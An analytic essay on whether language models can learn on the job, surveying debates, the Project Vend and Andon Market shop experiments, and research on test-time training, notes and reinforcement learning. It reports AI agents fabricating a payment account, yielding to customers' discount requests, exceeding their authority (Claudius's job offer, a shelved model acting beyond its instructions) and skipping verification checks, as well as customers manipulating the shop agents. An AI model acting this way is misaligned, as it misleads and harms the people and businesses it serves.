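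Lambert considers today's models general AI already, which settles much of the dispute by definition. His comparison with aircraft is still relevant under the occupational definition, but it supports him only if scaling or better memory produces the results that definition requires. Patel's complaint is also about results.

Zvi Mowshowitz answered Patel point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He agrees that continual learning is unsolved, but attributes much of the trouble to how Patel uses the tools. If a few rewritten paragraphs can teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a collection of good examples and start every session with it. To stop Claude Code from undoing an improvement, he could add a code comment explaining the reason for the change. Mowshowitz says he doesn't know whether such a comment already works.

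Mowshowitz says the saxophone comparison also leaves out several advantages of software. The notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words, the student can look up far more when needed, and the teacher can send in exactly the same student as often as he likes. The student can also write a program for a robot that plays the instrument. This last suggestion changes the task, but that may not matter to an employer who needs the music, however it is produced.

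Mowshowitz's strongest point is that hardly anyone has put as much effort into preparing a model for one job as goes into training people. A doctor in the United States needs a degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and many other employees bring in less than they cost for years. Models get less preparation partly because a better model would soon overtake the result. If progress stopped, companies would have more reason to invest, so Patel's estimate for a world without further progress may be too low. However, Patel says models are unattractive because they need an expensive adaptation for each job, and that adaptation would have to pay for itself in every office where the work differs.

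Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees that learning on the job is very useful and that mass automation of office work would require further progress. But he doubts that human learning is fundamentally different from how models learn. He suggests that people probably notice when something went well or badly and adjust, a process much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both.

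Greenblatt also disputes how often learning is the main obstacle. In his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay (2025), he guesses that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that developers haven't turned this into a convenient product. In mid-2025, he thought models failed at most useful tasks for other reasons. In software engineering, they couldn't match a person given three hours, even though a person learns little about the job in that time. Models can now complete longer tasks, which has removed much of that weakness, at least where answers can be checked. Learning may therefore limit a larger share of the remaining work than it did then.

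Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, disagreed with Patel mainly about the date. He gave even odds that AI systems would be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research that would produce this ability.

### What one user's experience can show

Patel's essay-writing sessions come close to an experiment, because the same model improves after he shows it his rewritten paragraph and loses that improvement in the next session. This is good evidence that the limit exists.

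Patel's experience is weaker evidence that better notes wouldn't help, because the model lacked a piece of text, and a file can hold text. He could test this by giving a model and a newly hired editor the same fifty of his past edits, with his reasons for each, and judging their next edits without knowing who made them. If the model did as well as the editor, his problem was missing information. If the model did well at first but only the editor kept improving over the following months, the problem was learning. In Continual Learning Bench, even systems that kept their whole history gained only modestly from it.

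Patel's experience counts against the rival explanation that adoption is slow because large companies have committees, old software and security rules that delay any new tool. He has a small business, a strong interest in AI and the freedom to choose his own tools, and he still hired a person to do the transcripts.

But he is one user of mid-2025 models, and he rated the results himself. Editing a podcast also depends heavily on one person's taste, which is hard to write down, so it may need more learning on the job than routine accounting does. His estimate of less than a quarter is a guess about what would happen if progress had stopped in June 2025. Because progress continued, nothing companies have done since then can confirm or refute it.

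### Running a shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a task closer to a whole job, running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack, while people did the restocking. It kept notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window.

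Claudius's shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.

The clearest failure to learn involved discounts. Claudius gave Anthropic's employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A lasting memory of the decision might have prevented this, but so might a greater willingness to refuse requests. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to whatever the latest customer wanted.

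The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. But Anthropic had also made many other changes, several of which addressed problems with causes other than the two limits.

| Problem in the first phase | Likely cause | Change in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
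| Selling below cost | Missing information and no research before quoting a price | Inventory system always shows the purchase price; instructions require research first |
| Bringing back discounts | Decision not retained, or eagerness to please | Stronger instructions and a second agent as chief executive |
| Inventing a payment account | Fabrication by the model | Tool that creates payment links |
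| Losing track of customers and orders | Missing tools | Customer database and reminders |

Anthropic says the mandatory procedures were among the changes that helped most. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to an institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. People had noticed the mistakes and written the rules. The business as a whole had learned from experience, but engineers did much of the learning for the model, as Dupoux and colleagues say they do for AI systems in general.

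Adding a supervisor helped less. The supervisor, a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius, so it shared many of its blind spots. This is a practical problem for the idea that agents can correct their errors by checking one another.

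Anthropic introduced the better models together with the new tools and rules, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models. The customers had also changed, as many employees had grown tired of asking for discounts, though some found new tricks. One falsely claimed that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated a similar machine into giving away its entire stock. These are mostly failures of adversarial robustness. Ordinary shops also have customers who try to confuse the manager, though fewer of them.

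### Andon Market

Andon Labs then tried a larger business with human staff. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the books, candles and games, set the prices and hired the employees. The shop opened on 10 April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found it "limping along" two weeks later, with high prices and no price tags.

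The best evidence about learning comes from a dispute over attendance at a store managed by Luna, an AI that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but did nothing more. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and decide whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

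The policy was in Luna's memory all along, so missing information doesn't explain this case. Luna could apply the policy once someone told it to look, but it failed to notice on its own that the rule applied. That is a problem for the view that written notes can replace lasting changes to the weights. A human manager who had written the policy might also forget it, but would probably remember it by the tenth late arrival. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. The same leniency that led Claudius to hand out discounts may also have contributed to the delay.

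We can learn less from the shop's finances. Luna had made sales but no profit by August, and in September, according to Slashdot, an SFGate reporter found no customers and mounting losses. But rent alone is $90,000 a year, new shops often lose money at first, and there was no similar shop nearby run by a human on the same budget for comparison. A person required to sell candles and novelty books on that street might have failed too. Luna, however, was free to sell something else, which might have been more sensible.

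### Software developers and firms

In software, models have made people much more productive without learning on the job as employees do. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (2026) found that merged work (changes accepted into a shared project) doubled. This is consistent with Patel's essays, in which he names coding as the exception to the limited value companies get from AI. He thinks written summaries work better in coding because so much of the job is already text.

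Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that coding activity rose far more than software releases did. Neither limited in-context learning nor limited robustness is needed to explain this gap. Suppose a release takes 40 hours of coding and 60 hours of planning, review and testing. If AI doubles coding speed, the release takes 80 hours instead of 100, so the same team can produce only 25% more releases.

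The hours of review depend partly on robustness, though. People check code partly because they can't trust it, and a model that almost never made a serious mistake would need less checking. A company could separate the explanations by looking at what reviewers do. If they approve most changes unaltered but have a long queue, the company has too few reviewers. If they spend their time finding errors that the model should have avoided, its unreliability is holding back releases. Reviewers may also reject changes because the model lacked information, such as a decision made in a meeting, or because it failed to learn and repeated a mistake they had corrected the week before.

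Patel rejects the idea that slow adoption explains the limited use of AI outside programming. In the December essay, he borrows Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants quickly find useful work in an economy new to them, so a system as capable as a person should too. He argues that a model should be even easier to hire, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already worked well.

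The comparison shows that adoption needn't be slow, but it leaves out some practical obstacles. Unlike an AI agent, an immigrant has a legal identity, can sign a contract and is personally responsible for fraud. Companies have procedures for giving a new employee limited access and monitoring their work, but many have none for an AI agent. These obstacles would delay the adoption of even a perfect model. They explain less of the delay in a small firm like Patel's, where the owner can hand over any task he likes.

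Workflows may also change to suit the models. A reader whom Mowshowitz quotes asks whether economic change requires humanlike labour or only reorganising work around what models do well. The gap between code and releases suggests that this reorganisation is unfinished. Reorganising work could make current models much more valuable and still leave people doing the parts that require months of experience.

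### A model held back for unreliability

Unreliability appears to have kept one model off the market. According to press reports, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model sometimes did things its instructions did not authorise. Slow adoption by customers and a shortage of reviewers can't explain this decision, because OpenAI made it before any customer had the model.

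An agent that exceeds its authority may still complete the task very well, unlike a model that fails in most perturbation tests. But in both cases a good average isn't enough. An accountant who follows the rules on 99 days out of 100 and moves a client's money without permission on the other is not 99% as useful as an honest one. The remedy depends partly on whether the instructions made the limits clear. If they were ambiguous, better information is part of the remedy. If the model understood the limits and exceeded them anyway, the problem lies in what its training rewarded.

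Greater ability can make this kind of unreliability more harmful. When Claudius exceeded its authority by offering someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, a colleague corrected it and no harm followed. A model that can carry out long tasks with access to computer systems can do harm before anyone notices, so a developer may have to hold it to a stricter standard than its weaker predecessors. The shelving therefore shows that unreliability can delay a capable model, but not that the model was less reliable than earlier ones or that further training couldn't fix it.

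## Attempts to let models learn after training

When Claudius kept selling goods at a loss, people noticed the problem and wrote the rules that fixed it. Researchers want AI systems to learn from such mistakes on their own. A system can keep what it learns in the model's context, in files outside the model, or in the model's weights.

### Context, notes and weights

Suppose an agent processes a company's invoices and discovers, when the bank rejects a payment, that invoices above €10,000 need a second signature.

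The simplest way to keep this lesson is to leave the whole episode in the context. When the next large invoice arrives, the model's input includes the earlier attempt, the rejection and the new invoice. This requires no training, and every detail is immediately available. But the model has to process a longer text for every task. Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the history roughly quadruples the attention computation. Eventually the context window fills up, and some of the text has to be removed.

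The agent could instead write "Invoices over €10,000 need a second signature" to a file. Before later tasks, it searches its files, and the harness puts any matching notes into the context. Storage is cheap, people can read and correct the notes, and a new model can use them. The method fails if the agent writes down the wrong lesson, doesn't find the right note or doesn't apply it. Luna, the shop manager, for example, had written a good attendance policy but didn't look for it.

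A training procedure can put the lesson in the weights by turning the episode into examples, measuring how far the model's output is from the desired output, and adjusting the weights. Many systems adjust only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen ones. The lesson then takes up no context. But training takes computation, and so does giving each customer different weights, because providers save money by processing many customers' requests together with one shared copy. A single rejected payment is also very little to train on, and the update can damage the model's other abilities.

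Hou and colleagues review research on this damage. One group found that forgetting during successive rounds of fine-tuning got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. Another found that some of the apparent forgetting was recoverable, because the models still had the knowledge but no longer applied it to the old tasks. Mixing a little of the old training data into the new kept forgetting close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion weights. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples the model didn't generate itself, which can pull it far from its earlier behaviour.

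### In-Place Test-Time Training

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while the model is in use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this in an existing transformer without adding a new kind of layer. A transformer alternates attention with blocks that process each token separately and store much of the model's general knowledge. In each block chosen for training, the method updates only the last weight matrix and freezes the other weights.

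The model reads its text in chunks of, for example, 1,024 tokens:

1. It processes a chunk with the current matrix.
2. For each token in the chunk, it computes a target *v* from the tokens that come next.
3. It updates the matrix and goes on to the next chunk.

With η as the step size and the sum running over the tokens in the chunk, the update is

new matrix = old matrix + η Σ *vₜzₜ*ᵀ

If a later token produces the numbers *q*, the update changes the block's output by

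η Σ *vₜ* (*zₜ* · *q*)

An attention layer computes the same kind of sum in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. Suppose a document mentions "drone D-998", the word "drone" produces *z* = (1, 0), and *v* represents "D-998". When "drone" appears again in a later chunk, *z* · *q* is 1, and the output moves towards "D-998". A word that produces (0, 1) gives a product of 0, so its output stays the same. Earlier methods usually stored the current token instead of the next one. Feng and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, their target raises the probability of the right next token, while the older target has almost no effect on that probability.

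They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, on about 35 billion more tokens, once with the method and once without. They compared the two versions on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and use information in long texts.

| Length of text (tokens) | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| 64,000 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| 128,000 | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 256,000 | 41.7% | 43.9% |

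Models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights gained two to three points at 64,000 tokens. The researchers also trained 4-billion-weight models from scratch on contexts of 8,000 tokens. On texts twice that long, the method raised a standard transformer's score from 6.6% to 20.0%.

These gains come from making better use of a long text. The matrix returns to its pretrained values at the end of each document, so the model loses a correction as completely as if it had only been in the context. The experiments don't show what would happen if the changes accumulated over a thousand documents.

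### Nested Learning

Google's Nested Learning is meant to keep some information for longer. The review essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes it in terms of how often each part of a model changes. Attention adapts to every new token but keeps nothing once the context is gone. The blocks between the attention layers keep what they learned in training but never change afterwards. Google's design, called Hope, covers the range between these two with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds.

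For example, one block might update every 1,000 tokens, another every 10,000 and a third every 100,000. Each adds up corrections during its interval and applies them to its weights at the end. The fast block can pick up new details quickly, while information that reaches the slow block should survive longer because its weights change less often. The full design also replaces attention with a memory network that updates its own weights and adjusts its own rules for what to store and forget.

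In one experiment, models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, a model largely lost the first language after learning the second. A model with three levels of updating blocks did nearly as well as when it had learned only one language. This is direct evidence that such a model can largely avoid catastrophic forgetting, but the experiment tested a sequence of only two languages.

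The researchers built one version of Hope from a Llama model with 8 billion weights and trained it on 15 billion more tokens. The largest Hope model they trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, less than 1% as many as GPT-3. After fine-tuning, Hope answered more than 90% of questions correctly on a benchmark with texts of 10 million tokens, but standard transformers were better at exact recall from shorter texts. Almost all of Hope's weights can change during a session, which would make it expensive to serve to many separate users.

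### Better prediction without recall

A model can get better at predicting a text without being able to answer questions about it later. In *Beyond Perplexity* (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text), Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 24 papers on test-time training and related kinds of memory. Most of the papers reported better prediction, better use of long texts or higher rewards on tasks. These results don't show that a model can be told a fact once by a user and use it after the conversation is no longer available. Song, Chen and colleagues place In-Place Test-Time Training among the papers whose evidence supports only adaptation to the text being read. Many of the papers claim no more than that, and the problem arises when other people cite them as evidence of memory.

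Song and colleagues gave Qwen3 models of three sizes, up to 8 billion weights, a sentence containing a made-up access code and made one update to a LoRA adapter. Then they removed the sentence and asked for the code. The update made the right answer more probable in every model, but none of them produced it, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed.

Both results can be true because a model writes the most probable token. If the right token starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, reducing the loss by 0.5 on the usual measure raises that probability to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the model still writes something else.

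After a stronger update, the smallest model recalled 73% of the codes when asked directly and 54% when the question was reworded. But the model then passed only 10% of the checks on unrelated questions, down from 98%.

Outside memory handled corrections better. When a code changed, the model with the single update never gave the old code or the new one in 72 cases, while a model using a memory that replaced the old entry gave only the new code in 68 of them. However, searching the memory became unreliable when the researchers added similar-looking decoys. A simple keyword search found the right entry in all 48 easy cases but never ranked it first in the 48 cases with decoys.

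Updating an adapter once is much cruder than In-Place Test-Time Training or Hope, which prepare the model in advance to benefit from its own updates. The zero scores are therefore weak evidence of how well those methods could remember a user's facts, but they do show that finding out requires asking the model for those facts.

### Notes for a frozen model

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested notes on customer service for a bank. All three work at The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory software used in the experiment, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released their data and test software for others to check.

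The agent talked to simulated customers in 97 tasks and could search about 700 policy documents. It succeeded only if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state. It went through all 97 tasks once, then repeated the set three times. After each attempt, it wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition, it learned only whether it had succeeded. In a second, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Finally, each model read the notes the other had written in the second condition.

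| Average success over four rounds | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Notes from knowing only the outcome | 10.3% | not tested |
| Notes from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's notes | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Notes from corrections raised the number of tasks Sonnet 5 solved from 26 in the first round to 48 in the fourth, a large gain for a model whose weights never changed. The notes also transferred between models, so a company could keep them when it replaces its model. But Sonnet 5 still failed half the tasks in the fourth round, even though it had received the solution after every earlier failure.

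In the first round, the agent with memory did about as well as one without (with Sonnet 5, 26 tasks against 22), even though by the later tasks its memory held lessons from most of the others. The notes therefore helped when the same case came back, but hardly at all with new cases. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks are largely independent, each depending on its own rule. If so, the experiment mainly tests remembering a case, whereas Patel's complaint was about getting better at a job.

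### The Apple and UC San Diego comparison

A study from November 2026 tests that more directly. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared learning in context, learning in weights and combinations of the two on the same tasks. They used one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, and 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 bugs in a Python library called xarray;
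- 21 tasks that involve managing files through a set of apps;
- 22 measurements of temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory;
- 44 faulty queries for a financial database.

The tasks in each environment have something in common that an agent can learn, such as where the library keeps certain functions or which commands an app accepts. For each new task, the procedure was as follows:

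1. The agent makes 16 separate attempts, and the share that succeed is its score.
2. The learning method receives the attempts and their results. It adds some of them to the context, updates the weights, or does both.
3. The agent makes at least 16 more attempts, which provide further experience but don't count towards the score.
4. After learning from those as well, the agent moves to the next task.

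The agent is scored on each task before it learns anything from that task, so it can raise its score only by using what it learned on other tasks. The researchers ran every method with five different task orders.

To learn in context, the agent reread full records of earlier attempts, with no summaries or searches. The best of four rules for choosing records was to keep one successful attempt per task and stop adding more once the records reached the limit of about 76,000 tokens.

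The main method for learning in weights was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The update makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail with the same reward, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The researchers also tried self-distillation, which gives a copy of the model a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. The model, which is not given this extra information, is then trained to match the copy's predictions.

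The table shows success rates in per cent, using the best rule for context.

| Method | Programming | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Experience in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
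| Context and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Putting experience in the context added 20.6 points. Reinforcement learning added 8.2 points by itself but only 2.2 when the experience was already in the context, so most of what it taught the agent was also available from the records. The 2.2-point gain is also uncertain, because the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points and the score on the app tasks went down.

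Other comparisons also support combining the methods, though. Reinforcement learning raised the average score under all four context rules. The largest gain was 6.3 points, under a rule that also kept failed attempts, and the score under that rule improved in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. In two larger environments, with 32 and 64 tasks, reinforcement learning added 6.4 and 4.3 points to the score of the best context rule, but the researchers tried only one task order in each.

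Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested trained agents' new weights and records separately to see where the learning was stored. When one agent retried the programming tasks it had learned from, it solved 43.8% of them with both, 32.1% with only its new weights, and 23.6% with only its records. The weight update had therefore stored something that lasted without the records. In the app environment, however, an agent with only the new weights did worse than the original model.

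### Why experienced agents skipped checks

Experience made the agents faster. They gradually all but stopped looking up the apps' documentation, and their success rate rose. But they also stopped taking steps that experience can't replace. In the last task of one database series, the experienced agent submitted a query without running it in all 16 attempts, while the agent with no experience always ran a query first.

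The difference arises because an old record can replace some steps but not others. If an app accepted a command yesterday, it will probably accept it today, so looking it up again wastes time. But the agent can't use a record of yesterday's query to check whether today's returns the right rows. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the agent learns to skip familiar steps and then also skips ones it still needs.

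Reinforcement learning can correct this habit because it rewards results on the current task. If attempts that include a check succeed more often, the update makes checking more likely. In the database environment, agents with both methods at first ran fewer queries before submitting, like those that had only the records. Later in the series, they ran more, moving back towards the level of the inexperienced agent. In the other environments, they checked more but still did few unnecessary lookups. Self-distillation didn't restore the checks as consistently. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the copy acting as teacher also learns from its context and so may take the same shortcuts.

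In one app task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people by requesting money from three roommates. In one failed attempt, the agent with only the records asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished. In another attempt, the agent with both methods worked out the correct share, $29.75, and read the requests back before finishing. The agent with both methods succeeded in all 16 of its attempts, while the agent with only the records succeeded in 10.

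But the agent inspected the result in only 7 of those 16 attempts, so the checks can't explain all of the improvement. In one database task, the agent with both methods ran a query in every attempt and succeeded twice. With self-distillation in place of reinforcement learning, it never ran a query but succeeded six times. A check helps only if the agent can tell that the result is wrong. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that the checks caused the higher scores, and they propose testing this by forcing or blocking checks.

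The model also got 32 attempts at each task and a reliable verdict on every attempt, which a deployed agent rarely gets. For example, an agent that prepares tax returns files each return once and may hear about a mistake a year later. The model was small and answered without extended reasoning, and a stronger model might check its work without being trained to. The main experiment measured improvement within one environment and didn't test whether the updates damaged the model's general abilities.

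### Will ordinary tools be enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay by a software developer, argues that for most practical purposes nobody needs to update the weights of a model in use. Instead, after each task, the model would write short notes that always stay in its context and longer documentation that it can look up. The essay gives a rough estimate of how long the space for notes would last. If a model has a million-token context window and needs half of it for the current task, 500,000 tokens are left for notes, which is enough for 50 days at ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task. By then a new model may be available, which can take over the notes, shorten them and continue. Individually trained weights would be harder to transfer, because someone would have to repeat the training on the new model.

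The developer admits that notes don't work very well yet. To write a good one, a model has to identify which parts of its knowledge came from the current task and predict what a fresh copy would do with the note. Some models also use notes at the wrong time. In the developer's tests, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple. The developer proposes, but hasn't tried, training models by scoring how well later copies perform with their notes. Most of the later tasks would be similar, but some would be quite different, so that models also learn when to ignore a note.

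The large gain from context in the Apple and UC San Diego comparison and the strong performance of plain full-context learning in Continual Learning Bench both support the essay. But those results came from full records, which take up far more room than notes. When the Apple agents replaced old records with new ones as space ran out, their 76,000 tokens held only about six programming tasks, or roughly 12,000 tokens per task. A 1,000-token note would have to leave out more than nine tenths of that. The banking experiment suggests that short rules can preserve the answer to a particular case without helping much with the next one.

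*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues the opposite, that a large gain is within reach but unused. It claims that language models already surpass people in both stored knowledge and working memory, but can't move information from working memory into stored knowledge. It compares them to people with a form of amnesia who can't form new memories and rely on notebooks. Like Byrnes, it suggests that learning in context probably recombines ideas the model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones. If methods like Hope work at full scale, a company could pay for a model whose weights contain the company's code, documents and messages. Companies already pay more than $200,000 a year for a senior engineer, so even an expensive service might be worth it.

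The word "overhang" implies that mainly effort is missing, but there is little evidence for that. The published methods work in models much smaller than the leading ones, and they mostly improve how those models use long texts. The essay leaves open whether the methods will scale.

The two essays disagree partly about what there is to learn. The rule about signatures on large invoices fits in one sentence, so a note is enough. A biologist's ability to recognize macrophages is hard to put into words, so weight updates could have an advantage there. The tasks in the Apple comparison are closer to the invoice rule, since much of what an agent has to learn is where things are and which commands work. A better test of the overhang would use skills that are hard to describe and continue long after the context is full, to see whether agents that update their weights keep improving when the others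 stop.

### Douglas's prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. As of late November, no leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its own weights as each customer uses it. They have instead released better ways to manage context and notes, such as saved memories, compaction and files of project instructions for programming agents. ByteDance has published the code for In-Place Test-Time Training, but that method discards what it has learned at the end of each document.

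If only changes to the weights count as learning, as *Transformer* defines it, the prediction hasn't come true so far. By Hou and colleagues' broader definition, many products now learn from use. Whether they learn satisfactorily depends on the standard, but few employers would be satisfied with an agent that fails half its tasks after receiving the solutions. A laboratory may have a better system that it hasn't released.

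In August 2025, Dario Amodei said that the problem may be easier than it seems. His statement is harder to check because he gave no date or test. It could turn out to be right if weight updates prove easy to get working, or if they prove mostly unnecessary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* mentions an interview with Patel in which Amodei also discussed using context and memory in place of weight updates. The experiments of 2026 give more support to the second possibility, at least for work where the lessons fit in the context and the agent soon learns whether it succeeded.

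## Scale and AI-assisted research

Methods that change a model's weights while it is in use have so far worked only at small scale. Some researchers don't think such a method is needed to overcome the limits in in-context learning and robustness. Lambert, for example, expects continued scaling to be enough. Others expect AI systems to take over more of AI research and find the missing method themselves. In either case, the premise that the two limits will persist would be false.

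### What the capabilities index shows

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the calculation uses item response theory, a statistical method for comparing test takers who answered different questions. In its usual form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

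Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The method fits these values to all the known scores at once, so it can rate a model that has been run on only some of the benchmarks.

On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without extended reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The best reasoning model scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. Another Epoch AI analysis estimates that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

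The gains are large and steady, but they don't show which abilities improved. Suppose an index averages 40 tests, only one of which measures learning over a series of tasks. If a model gains 10 points on the other 39 and nothing on that one, the average still rises by 9.75. Epoch's calculation is more sophisticated than an average, but it also describes each model with a single number. When a model does worse on one benchmark than its capability predicts, the calculation treats the shortfall as noise, although it may be evidence of a particular limit. And because the index can rate a model from a subset of the benchmarks, a model can score high without being tested on learning from experience.

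Models look less capable in tests on real work. On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI published the results of giving six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest index scores (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, and he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5 (*AI #197*, December 2026).

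The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, at a quality a paying client would accept. When the benchmark appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. On Epoch's index of general capability, GPT-5.5 is about a point ahead of Opus 4.8, well within the margin of error, and less than four points behind Fable 5. Models with similar general capability can therefore complete similar or very different shares of the projects. Some of the rise from 2.5% is due to the newer models' better harnesses.

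Even a high score on tests of economically valuable work would leave the question open. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job. For example, an agent that draws one building from a complete brief hasn't shown that it can learn what a particular architect's clients like.

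### The cost of inefficient learning

The main objection to relying on scale is that language models need far more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, while a child probably hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The comparison is rough, since GPT-3 learned many facts that no child knows, and the child also learns from seeing and touching things. But the difference is a factor of thousands. Scaling compensates for inefficient learning with more data and computation but doesn't necessarily make the learning more efficient, so a scaled-up model may still struggle with anything for which little data exists. LeCun made this point in May 2026 with a line he attributes to the psychologist Jean Piaget, "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know" (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

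Reinforcement learning is especially inefficient. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

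Ord used OpenAI's published charts to work out what this means for scaling. They show how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its score rose from about 20% to 80% when OpenAI gave it 100 times as much computation to answer with, but only from about 33% to 66% when OpenAI used 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in training computation therefore added about half as many percentage points, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. OpenAI's next chart is roughly consistent with this estimate, since 10,000 times more reinforcement learning took its models from 26% to 88% on another version of the test.

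Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining as the one before. Two earlier studies estimated that matching the resulting gain in performance takes about 1,000 times more computation when the model is used. Ord doubled the number of factors of ten to get the figure for reinforcement learning, which is about 1,000,000 times more computation.

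| Gain to be matched | Increase in reinforcement learning required |
|---|---|
| 3 times as much reasoning per answer | 10 times |
| 100 times as much reasoning per answer | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 1,000,000 times |

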